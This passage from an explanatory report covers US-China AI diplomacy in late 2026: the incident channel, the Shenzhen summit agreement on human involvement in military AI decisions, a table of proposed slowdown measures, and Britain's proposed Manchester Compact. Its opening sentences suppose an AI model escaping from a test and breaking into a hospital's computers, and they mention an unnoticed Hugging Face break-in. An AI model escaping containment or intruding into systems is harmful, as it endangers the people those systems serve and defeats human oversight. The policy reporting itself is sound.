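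If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A quick call through the channel could explain what had happened. But the company would first have to notice the problem and tell its government, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

Neither government promised to slow down. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

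The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Afterwards he reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording left the scope unclear, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles might break the first rule but not the second. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety without specifying the guardrails. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20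 summit in Miami.

| Measure | Who | Status in early December 2026 | Would it slow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Agreed in September | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions | United States and China | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreed with outside groups, voluntary | Not by themselves |
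| 14-day wait and six-week training delay | Anthropic alone | Under way, voluntary | Slightly |
| 60 to 90-day wait and capability thresholds | American frontier companies | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
| Mutual pacing under threat of throttling | United States and China | Proposed by Goldstein and Salib | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Proposed by Britain | Not as announced |

The Manchester Compact is the newest of these proposals. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

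The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach further than one among democracies. But the G20 works by consensus, and Washington has asked it not to govern AI. Britain may therefore have to settle for voluntary principles. Those could still be useful if they included a shared definition of an AI incident, which the channel between Washington and Beijing lacks.
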